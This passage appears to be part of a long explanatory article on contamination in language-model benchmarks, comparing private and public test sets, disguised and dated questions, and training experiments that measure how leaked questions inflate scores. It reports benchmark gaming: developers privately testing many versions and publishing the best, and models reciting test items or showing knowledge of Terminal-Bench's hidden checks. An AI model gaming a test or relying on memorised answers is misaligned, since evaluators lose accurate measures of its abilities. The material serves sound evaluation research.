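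Passing all four tests does not prove that two sets match. For one of the older models, the difference in difficulty was 3.3 points with a margin of 8 either way, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed. A pass is also weaker evidence when the set has been rewritten until it passed. The method didn't work for all of TruthfulQA, because the benchmark's creators had made part of it by removing every question that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available to filter new questions. Haimes and colleagues matched only the unfiltered questions in one category, misconceptions.

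On those questions, some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on TruthfulQA than on the twin. GPT-4 had a gap of 11.1 points, but none on GSM1k, possibly because a strong model can calculate the answer to an arithmetic problem it has never seen but can't work out from first principles whether tomato juice removes the smell of skunk. Differences in difficulty that the tests missed could explain some of the smaller gaps, but are unlikely to explain one of 16 points.

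### Splitting one pool of questions

Someone starting a new benchmark can avoid most of this matching by writing all the questions first and then dividing them at random, so that the public and private parts differ only by chance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark design, recommends holding some items back for later use.

The public part shows developers and readers what the questions are like, and the private part produces the scores. A careful author also keeps a reserve of questions that no model sees until there is reason to suspect a leak. If a model then does clearly better on the private questions than on the reserve, the private questions have probably leaked. Zhang and colleagues kept a small reserve for GSM1k because they had to send the private problems to the servers of companies such as OpenAI. The reserve consisted of problems that passed every quality check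 but were not in the final set. If these were among the 170 that the team dropped to match answer sizes, they will have differed slightly from the final set, and a random selection would have made a better reserve.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, has 30% public and 70% private cases. To check that this split could reveal cheating, its developers gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and their reference answers along with each question, and trained a smaller medical model on the public cases. Both systems were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. The developers can compare real models with these examples of extreme contamination, though a model that had seen only a few paraphrased cases would be much harder to spot.

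A random split can leave one part with too many questions on some topic. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai law, avoids this by taking 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law for its private part of 500. A second, published part has the same make-up. However, the questions come from real court decisions and the reference answers are copies of what the courts decided, so a model may have read the decisions even though the selection is private.

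Comparing scores on the public and private questions reveals little about contamination unless the questions were divided at random. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions on the rules that Australian doctors have to follow, of which 30 are public and 112 are private. Models did slightly worse on the public questions, but Epstein rightly does not treat this as evidence against contamination, since the public questions could be harder. Publishing a hash of the private questions would help with another doubt, which is whether the author altered them after seeing the results. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code, so outsiders could later confirm that the private set had stayed the same.

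Epstein, a general practitioner who wrote AusClinBench alone, recorded the source and the exact sentence behind each answer, and a program checks whether that sentence still appears in the source. But no second doctor has reviewed the answers. After 28 models had taken the test, Epstein had to correct an answer that relied on an outdated guideline.

### Questions from unpublished research

A private question can still have a published answer, and a model that is good at searching may find it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, tried to avoid this by using questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. The 11 authors had solved them, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had not put the answers online or mentioned them in talks. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps towards a larger result. One question is whether a certain inequality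 always holds when two polynomials are combined in a particular way.

The authors published all ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. During that time, anyone could test any model on the questions with full web access, because the answers could not be found online. The method needs only a short period of secrecy, but it uses up the questions, and the authors estimate that a typical mathematician comes across only a few suitable ones a year.

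Before publication, the team tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, partly to make sure the models did not find an existing answer. The team switched off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30. The team did not call the final set a benchmark, because ten questions are too few and they had set no rules for grading.

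*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) closed several of these gaps in June 2026. The organisers collected problems from other mathematicians, who agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system unless its provider stored nothing, and not to work for AI companies until after September. The contributors tried their problems on several models under those terms. This led the organisers to drop two whose solutions followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Choosing problems that models have just failed lowers the scores of similar models, so the results don't show how well AI does on research problems in general.

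The organisers then ran every test themselves, on computers they controlled and with a limit of 24 hours. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems, each a program that calls publicly available models. This produced 39 solutions, because one system failed to answer one problem. About 30 mathematicians reviewed the solutions, with at least two reading each one without knowing which system had written it. The organisers then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories.

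Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a proof its contributor had published for a similar problem. Some of their solutions followed the earlier paper almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. Nobody had published the answer to this problem, but most of the idea was available. Checking for existing answers can't fully prevent this, because nearly all research builds on earlier work.

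Grading proofs by hand also takes a lot of work. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a single well-defined answer, which is much easier to check than a proof, but a model can sometimes reach the right answer with faulty reasoning.

Once the organisers of First Proof publish a batch, its problems need the same precautions as any public test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the graded proofs to test AI systems that check mathematics. This required blocking the First Proof website and the code-sharing site GitHub, and checking which pages the systems had visited. Abouzaid and colleagues planned a third batch for August to October 2026.

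### Tests from one person's daily work

All of these projects needed money, many people or expert knowledge. Anyone who regularly uses a language model can build a much smaller test from their own work, without trying to match an existing benchmark. Edward Yang, a programmer who blogs as ezyang, explains how in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* (2025). Yang complains that the popular benchmarks consist of contest problems, teaching exercises and bug fixes, which are only a small part of what programmers want from a model.

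Yang works with a model as usual and considers adding a task to the test whenever the model fails it at the first attempt. The model has to be one of the best available, which keeps out tasks that are too easy. Yang also expected the model to succeed, which keeps out most tasks that are far too hard. Choosing tasks this way biases the test against the model that failed them, so the score is a poor basis for comparing that model with a rival.

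One of the tasks began when Yang wanted to convert a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. A program called agg could turn such recordings into animated GIFs, so Yang gave a model agg's source code and asked for a version that produced text. The model's version did not split the recording into frames quite as agg does, but the model got it right after Yang explained how agg groups changes into frames. Yang thought the explanation should not have been necessary and turned the original request into a test case.

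Writing the check is the slow part. Yang points out that the user has already noticed that a program is wrong and only has to turn that observation into code. A script sends the request to a model, extracts the program from the reply, runs it on prepared input and compares the output with the expected result. For the terminal recording, it could compare the model's frames with a correct set. The model passes or fails without a person or second model having to judge the answer. Yang also looks for a model or prompt that passes, because a test that nothing can pass may itself contain a mistake.

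The testing software is based on a program by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher whose *Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark* contains nearly 100 tests from past conversations with language models. Carlini wrote a small language for describing tests. Each test consists of a prompt and a way to check the reply, usually by running the model's code. A tool like this makes it easy to add tests, and the owner can run the whole collection on a new model for a few dollars.

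This method works best when a model has to write a complete program from a single request. Much of Yang's work is changing existing projects, which is harder to turn into tests. One option is to save the project as it was when the model failed and have each new model start from there. Another is to save only the conversation up to the failure and have a new model write the next reply. A program can then check the reply for a specific bad pattern, such as code that hides errors instead of handling them, without running the project.

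Yang does not recommend keeping such tests private. If many programmers published theirs, people could assemble a test suited to their own work, and model developers would learn where their models fail in practice. Yang would even like the makers of open models to train on the material, which would contaminate the tests.

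## The case for tests that stay public

Some researchers share Yang's preference for publishing tests. They can accept that models may have seen public questions and still object that secrecy makes matters worse, because readers of a private score have to take the evaluator's word that the questions are clear, the reference answers correct and the scoring fair. With a public test, anyone who doubts these things can inspect the questions and rerun the test. The developers of a private test for business AI systems concede in *IBIB* (2026) that a private set of questions is "unfalsifiable by the reader". They all work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems.

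### Errors and access

Outsiders can find wrong answers in a benchmark when it is public, and correcting them can change the results. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, both of which are public. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, give the example of GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned-up version. Most of Claude's apparent errors were probably faults in the benchmark.

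Private tests have faults too, but only the evaluator can look for them. A June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a mostly private mathematics test, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Until then, outsiders had little chance of learning how many problems were faulty.

Secrecy also restricts who can use a test. A student with a new model can run GSM8K the same evening, but has to ask permission to use a private test and can't read the questions the model got wrong. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private testing limits how often developers can measure their progress and puts open-source projects at a disadvantage. Those who want everything published would deal with contamination by continually adding new questions, according to *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and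 colleagues, who take a middle position themselves.

Even questions that no model has seen can produce a misleading ranking. On the website Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive constantly, so memorisation is a smaller problem. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one company privately tested 27 versions of a model there before making one public, which ranked second. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A private benchmark has the same weakness if developers can try many versions and publish only the best result.

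### Conflicts of interest

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, object to who runs the private tests. Their main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models on its SEAL leaderboards, using unpublished questions. OpenAI and Cohere were among its customers while it was grading their models. A company in this position has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its customers, and outsiders can't check whether it does because they can't read the questions.

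A bias could also arise without bad intent. If a company uses the same experts to write training answers for its customers and to judge models, the experts may prefer models that have learned to write as they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o in place of one company's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which response was better.

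GPT-4o and Claude each chose the copy trained on its own answers more often than the other copy, GPT-4o by 407 to 396 and Claude by 489 to 314. The Claude-trained copy therefore won 49% of the comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 61% with Claude. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, it was 7 points behind with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points ahead with Claude.

Bansal and Maini calculate a self-preference of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. The experiment can't show this, because the judges' totals differ by 93 choices for either copy (407 − 314 or 489 − 396). The percentages differ only because the paper divides 93 by two different sums. GPT-4o may have been neutral and Claude strongly biased, or the other way round. To find out, the researchers would have needed a judge with no connection to either copy.

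The simulation makes the worry plausible but does not show how large the bias would be with human experts. Bansal and Maini also say that they do not see the effect in the actual SEAL rankings. The bias would mainly affect tests in which someone judges the quality of answers. The GSM8K sprint problem has one correct answer, 540, so on a test like that an evaluator's bias could affect the results only through the choice of questions.

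Evaluators can depend on developers in other ways. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath questions. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who wants early access to the next model has a reason to accept such control. Anyone can run a public test on a released model and publish the score without asking the developer.

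### What private evaluators can do about it

Bansal and Maini want evaluators to declare their financial ties to developers. They also want the people who test models to be separate from those who help train them, much as financial firms have to keep some departments apart. They do not call for an end to private tests.

Such rules are hard to write well. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard can't remove an evaluator's interest in being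 invited back.

Truong and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private but publishing the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps the current questions secret, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades, which outsiders can use to judge the exam. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that leaks are a greater risk for AI tests than for exams, because exam candidates remember little. A published design also doesn't help anyone spot a wrong reference answer.

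*M-GATE* (2026) describes in full the method behind a private test of grammar and translation. Sample items that were never in the live test have been released, and simplified testing software is planned. The paper also reports a check of the test's panel of judges against professional annotators, and concludes that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items. That conclusion is too strong, because the check didn't cover the items. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) recommends tying each private score to fixed versions of the questions, prompts, code and judge model, so that an evaluator can't change any of them unnoticed.

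Keeping a test secret only temporarily answers more of the objection. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k eventually, and Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" whose rules require publication. The organisers would collect new tasks, encrypt them and publish a hash of the encrypted file. Developers would submit a fixed version of their model before seeing any task, which would prevent them from trying 27 versions on the test and reporting the best. The organisers would run every model with the same software and then release the tasks, code and results so that outsiders could check everything afterwards.

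Cruz and Aji present this as a plan, without results. Each event would need a new set of good tasks and organisers whom everyone trusts. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the organisers can't be sure the developer leaves it unchanged during the test. Cruz and Aji therefore want to report such models separately from those the organisers run themselves.

### Templates and disguises

People who want tests to stay public can deal with memorisation by publishing a template in place of a fixed question. A template for the GSM8K sprint problem has someone run s sprints of d metres, t times a week, and the answer is s × t × d. If s and t can each be any whole number from 2 to 9 and d has ten possible values, the template produces 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 problems. A model that has only memorised the original answer, 540, will get nearly all of them wrong.

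However, all 640 problems require the same two multiplications, so solving them shows that a model can do this kind of problem but is very little evidence that it can do the rest of school arithmetic. Anyone with the template can also generate as many practice problems as they like and train a model on them.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough disguise. It started with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and contestants must work out and apply the rules. They need no knowledge of the language, but a language model may have some. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the questions correctly. For example, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into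 Welsh.

The team disguised the languages by changing their spelling in ways that kept the problems solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" depends on the word's last vowel. It is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. Solvers can discover this rule because the two vowels in each pair sound alike in certain ways. A new spelling may swap the pair e, i for o, u, but it must not split a pair, or the problem could become unsolvable. Experts wrote rules like this for every problem, and a program produced up to six respelt versions of each. GPT-4o's score on problems missing the information needed to solve them fell from 8% to 2% after the respelling.

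The team tested 15 models, the newest from 2025. With all the information included, the best model scored about 59% on the original problems, but none scored above 48% on the respelt ones. Memorised questions can't explain the whole difference, because scores fell by a similar amount when the team respelt five problems from the 2025 competition and tested the models before those problems appeared online. Knowledge of the languages probably helped with the originals, since some of the largest drops came on problems about widely spoken languages, such as Japanese and Italian.

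Unfamiliar spelling may itself also make the problems harder. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, those given a respelt version scored 5.7 percentage points lower than those given the original. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 5.8 points lower on the respelt versions of the same problems. For these models and problems, the drop is about what the spelling alone would be expected to cause.

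The benchmark contains 6,995 question-answer pairs, but all are versions of about 1,000 pairs from 82 problems. Respelling a problem doesn't add a new grammatical rule to discover. Al-Lawati and colleagues also cite research in which models got past disguises because they had already trained on text disguised in the same way.

Islam and colleagues tackle the narrow coverage by having language models write new questions for each chapter of standard textbooks. To measure coverage, they sort the questions into N topics and compute

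H / log N, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of questions on topic i. The result is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions and 0 if all the questions are on one topic. Their 970 machine learning questions score 0.98. The 85 machine learning questions they took from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, score 0.81. The team paid $515 in model fees for 1,854 questions in three subjects, so replacing questions that leak would be cheap. Checking them is more expensive. Two experts spent 118 hours on samples, and the one for machine learning found wrong reference answers to 3 of 100 randomly chosen questions.

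### Dated questions and forecasts

An evaluator can also publish questions that are newer than a model's training data. Truong and colleagues cite an early comparison on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. According to Islam and colleagues, LiveBench adds questions every month from recent research papers, news articles and datasets, and a program checks the answers. *JFinBench* (2026) uses the latest Japanese financial certification exams, so its developers don't have to write their own questions.

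This works only if the evaluator knows when a model's training data ends. A recent date also doesn't guarantee new content, since an examiner may reword an old question.

Forecasting questions avoid both problems, because nobody knows the answers when the model replies. The evaluator asks for the probability p of some event and scores the forecast once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A good forecaster can be unlucky on any one question, so the evaluator needs many questions, and the results may take months.

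Unsolved mathematical problems work in a similar way, although nobody knows when an answer will come. Epoch AI (2026) has models attempt open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. By late October 2026, 17 of the problems had solutions. The solutions were all newer than the latest published training cut-off of any model in the test, so no model could have learned them from data up to that date.

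The main drawback of dated tests is that scores from different months are hard to compare. Suppose one model scores 60% on January's questions and a newer model scores 66% on June's. The newer model may be better, or June's questions may be easier. The evaluator can settle this by giving June's questions to the older model, but only if that model is still available. Giving January's questions to the newer model is less useful, because it may have trained on them. To compare models several years apart, the evaluator needs a chain of such overlaps, and the errors add up. Al-Lawati and colleagues make the same objection and add that each set of questions becomes outdated soon after its release.

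### Listing one of several correct answers

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) proposes publishing the questions without fully revealing the answers. The benchmark's author gives each question several correct answers and lists only one of them, chosen at random. For example, the sprint problem could ask for the weekly distance in metres and let the model choose whether to add one. Both 540 and 541 would then be correct, and the author would toss a coin to decide which to list. If the list shows 541, readers can't tell whether the true distance is 540 or 541 metres.

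If each question has two correct answers and the author lists only one, a model that solves the question still has to guess which answer is listed. Even a perfect model would therefore match the list only 50% of the time on average. A significantly higher score is a sign that the model has seen the list.

Chance alone will push some uncontaminated models slightly above 50%. On n questions, a perfect model that has not seen the list averages n/2 matches, with a standard deviation of √n/2. With 100 questions, that is 50 matches, give or take 5. It would get 60 or more about 3% of the time, so a score of 60% is suspicious but not conclusive. With 1,000 questions, it would score 55% or more less than 0.1% of the time. Ishida and colleagues report that the method detected contamination accurately across a wide range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

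The method can miss contamination in weaker models. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the questions, has memorised the listed answers to a share c, and never matches the list with a wrong solution. Its expected score is

S = a/2 + c(1 − a/2)

This is above 1/2 only if

c > (1 − a)/(2 − a)

A model that can solve 60% of the questions has to memorise about 29% of the list before its expected score passes 50%. If it memorises 20%, its score rises from 30% to 44%, a large gain that goes undetected because the score is still below 50%. For a model that can solve 95%, memorising 5% of the list is enough to pass 50%. Training on worked solutions without seeing the list raises the share of questions a model can solve, but can't take its expected score above 50%.

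The random choice also makes models harder to tell apart, because true accuracies of 60% and 70% become scores of 30% and 35%. The difference halves while the chance variation stays about the same, so the author needs about four times as many questions to separate the two models as reliably.

### Questions that models can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues go further and propose hiding the text of the questions while still letting anyone run the test. Their proposal relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text. Each of a Transformer's many layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The model uses these to retrieve information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The software usually stores the keys and values in a KV cache so that the model does not have to process the whole text again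 for each new token.

Under the proposal, the benchmark's author runs each question through an "anchor" model, then publishes the KV cache, the last token's internal state from the next-to-last layer, and the correct answer in plain text. The anchor model can continue from the cache and internal state as if it had just read the question. Normal training needs the question's actual tokens, but a crawler that copied the file would get only numbers and the answer.

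Other models can't use the anchor model's numbers directly. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest translating them with formulas calculated from the two models' weights. In the longer term, they propose describing each text by its similarity to a few hundred shared reference texts, which should work for any model. They cite successful experiments with related kinds of translation. The files would take up about 50 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens for one older model, though the team estimates that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes.

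Al-Lawati and colleagues do not report a trial of the complete scheme, which is still only a proposal. They acknowledge that attackers have recovered the original text from KV caches, mainly in models with an older design. It may be easier to add an instruction telling the model to repeat the question, since a model that can answer from the cache may also be able to do that. A cheating developer could also load the cache and train the model to produce the published answer. The scheme therefore protects better against accidental contamination than against cheating.

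The scheme is also a poor fit for long conversations and for tasks in which a model's actions change what it sees next. Outsiders usually can't load a cache into a model that runs on its developer's servers, so they would need the developer's help. People can't read the encoded questions, so they would have to trust the author about their quality, as they do with a private test. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest publishing a few questions in plain text and checking that models score about the same on the original and encoded versions, but neither step would reveal every faulty question.

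Existing benchmarks use simpler protections. Users of *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, must accept conditions before seeing the questions, and the testing software keeps the reference answers encrypted on disk. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language teaching, publishes 1,000 tasks with their answers and a canary string. Both benchmarks also keep some matching questions private to check for contamination.

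## How much of a public score comes from memory

Some developers and researchers think memory explains little of what strong models score on public tests. A model that can already solve a question gains nothing from having seen it, and a few copies of a question among trillions of words may barely affect the finished model. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) quote OpenAI's conclusion in its GPT-4 technical report that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results". Their own experiments led them to doubt the common assumption that even a small leak invalidates a result.

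In the formula S − a = c(m − a), this view means that m − a is small. That must be true for a model with a true accuracy of 95%, since memory can add at most five points. But developers mostly compare their best models on tests that are still hard, where the true accuracy may be 40% or 60% and memory can add much more. On those tests the view depends on the claim that a few copies have no lasting effect, which only experiments can check. Developers also disagree with one another. Bordt and colleagues note that Meta, in its report on Llama 3, estimated gains from contamination of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

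### Planting questions in the training data

Researchers who plant test questions in training data know exactly which questions the model has seen. Bordt and colleagues pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and removed near-duplicates. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted the others at random points in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each. They trained models from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio known as "Chinchilla" after the model that popularised it. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

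| Weights | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the questions added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the largest, so larger models seem to need fewer copies for the same gain. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy of 10,000 questions, about 0.003% of the training data of the 774-million-weight model, could add as much as 3 points on those questions.

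These models only had to choose between given answers. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models that had to write out solutions to competition problems. Ten copies of the test in the training text had no effect on the score, while about a hundred raised it to the maximum. A hundred copies come to some 140 million tokens, or about 2% of the training text of their largest model, and an accidental leak is very unlikely to make up that large a share.

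Reciting a long solution is harder than picking a multiple-choice answer because one wrong token can throw the model off. A model with a 99% chance of producing each correct token gets through a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this effect when they changed how the models chose their tokens. Heavily contaminated models recited almost perfectly when they always took the most probable token, but their scores fell by a factor of up to 40 when they drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Lightly contaminated models lost only about half their score.

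This is good evidence that word-for-word recall adds little to scores on tests with long answers, unless there are very many copies. But a stronger model doesn't have to recite the whole solution. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 237 at the end of a faulty AIME calculation, it needed to remember only the final number. Experiments on models too small to do any competition mathematics can't measure how often a capable model combines its own working with a remembered answer.

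Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used two larger models with 8 billion weights each. Both were trained in the same way on 500 billion tokens, but one also received questions from five benchmarks, with each question appearing between 1 and 256 times. The clean model's score is roughly what the contaminated model would have scored had it not seen those questions. The team then simulated many 500-question tests in which the contaminated model had seen 30% of the questions.

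On MMLU, the contaminated model's score was off by about 1.8 points when the leaked questions appeared once, 6.4 points when they appeared 16 times, and 13.1 points when they appeared 64 or 256 times. Since c is 0.3, an error of 13.1 points means exposure raised accuracy on the leaked questions by about 44 points. Sixteen copies raised it by about 21 points, and one copy by at most 6, because part of such a small error is chance.

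The error also depends on the benchmark. At 64 or 256 copies, it was 24.0 points on PopQA, a test of factual trivia, but only 4.6 on WinoGrande, where each question has two options, so random guessing gets about half of them right.

The simulation also supports the claim that a model gains nothing from leaked copies of questions it can already solve. When the clean model found the leaked questions easy, the error was only 0.5 points, even with at least 64 copies of each. When it found them hard, the error was 29.2 points out of a possible 30, so the copies had turned nearly every hard question from wrong to right. A developer who knows only that 30% of a benchmark leaked therefore can't tell whether to subtract nothing or almost 30 points. Hard questions may well leak most, because people like to discuss them online.

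Singh's LeakScale experiment tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Singh put each of the arbitrary facts behind the tasks into two training records and repeated each record 32 times, so a model fine-tuned on a fact saw it 64 times. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and on whether the task was in Python or SQL. If a model guesses among the four options when it doesn't remember the fact, these gains mean that it remembered about 4 to 14% of the facts. However, Singh applied the fine-tuning at only 28 to 44% of its full strength, and the gains might have been larger at full strength.

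The gains were practically the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and still between 2.8 and 5.6 points when the names and structure of the data changed as well. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording eliminated the whole gain. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models had memorised strings of text, whereas Singh's had learned to connect a name with a value, and a paraphrase leaves that connection intact. Testing a model on reworded questions can therefore miss part of what memory contributes.

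### How the effect fades

A question that leaks early in training may be followed by trillions of tokens of other text. Bordt and colleagues found that the gain from leaked questions depends heavily on how much text the model is trained on. With 12 copies of each question spread through the training data, their smallest model gained 18 points after training on 40 tokens per weight, but had no measurable gain after 300 tokens per weight. Developers now often train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. The open model OLMo-7B, for example, had about 350 tokens per weight.

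To measure forgetting, the team inserted all the copies in one early stretch of training and then continued on clean text. After another 100 tokens per weight, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that the effect faded, but in that study 144 copies still left a statistically significant advantage.

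A test on OLMo-7B had similar results. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of every question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After they ran 13% of the remaining normal training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, the model no longer differed significantly from a version trained without the added questions. On the other two, it kept a gain of about 2 points.

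Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and λ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. After T steps, the share of an earlier update that remains is

(1 − γλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−γλT)

With a learning rate γ of 0.0003 and weight decay λ of 0.1, one step removes 0.003% of an earlier update, and after 100,000 steps 5% of it is left. In practice γ changes during training, so the calculation multiplies together a separate factor for each step. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster than this formula predicts, and that they forget somewhat even without weight decay.

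They estimate from the published settings that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the questions in the first 40% of its training data. For Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, they estimate 10%, assuming Meta used a typical decay setting. The calculation doesn't show that Llama would have forgotten questions leaked in the other 90%, although real forgetting is probably faster than the estimate.

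Models also need fresh text to forget. When the team kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank at first and then settled above zero. Models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly throughout training. Copies of a popular benchmark are probably spread in roughly this way, because they appear all over the web.

The biggest gap in the argument is test material that leaks late in training. Benchmark questions often enter in the last stages, when developers add question-and-answer data to improve particular skills, which is how the reworded GPQA questions got into Soofi S. Little training is left after that for the model to forget them. Forgetting is a good reason to discount a few stray copies in an early web crawl, but not a test that a developer has mixed into the final training data.

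### Models that recite whole tests

Some released models can still reproduce test material from their training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the test's next questions, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

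The team counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out all of it, including any options and the reference answer. ERNIE did this for 80.1% of GSM8K, 85.4% of the science test OpenBookQA and 96.3% of the programming test HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 0.8%, 0% and 9.1%, respectively.

Qin and colleagues recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek's model 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 1.3.

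These losses overstate what memory added on the leaked questions, because the method assumes the model could not have solved any of them without memory. ERNIE's GSM8K score dropped by 74 points, from 91.2 to 17.2. But the questions it did not recite make up only 19.9% of the test, so it got about 86% of them right. It got about 92% of the recited questions right. If both groups are equally difficult and ERNIE had memorised none of the unrecited questions, memory added about 5 points to its score, not 74. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives about 1 point.

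Those low figures could be serious underestimates. A model that has memorised 80% of a test has probably also seen the rest, and the strict matching rule would miss any question it remembers imperfectly. The true inflation on GSM8K could be anywhere from about 5 to 74 points. The recitations alone can't narrow that range, but they do show that a very large c doesn't have to mean very large inflation.

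Qin and colleagues also repeated two tests of assistants that carry out long tasks. In one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a model works through tasks on a computer, and hidden checks decide whether it has succeeded. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden checks use. When Kimi K3.1 Pro solved tasks normally, a judge model found such apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

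The other test made small changes to 89 software tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder. But the hidden rules are difficult to explain without some exposure to the test, so even capable recent models can have memorised material from current benchmarks.

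### Gaps between public and private questions

The public-private gap lets evaluators look for inflation without access to the training data. If a₁ is the accuracy the model would have on the public questions without exposure, and a₂ its accuracy on the private ones, then

gap = (a₁ − a₂) + c(m − a₁)

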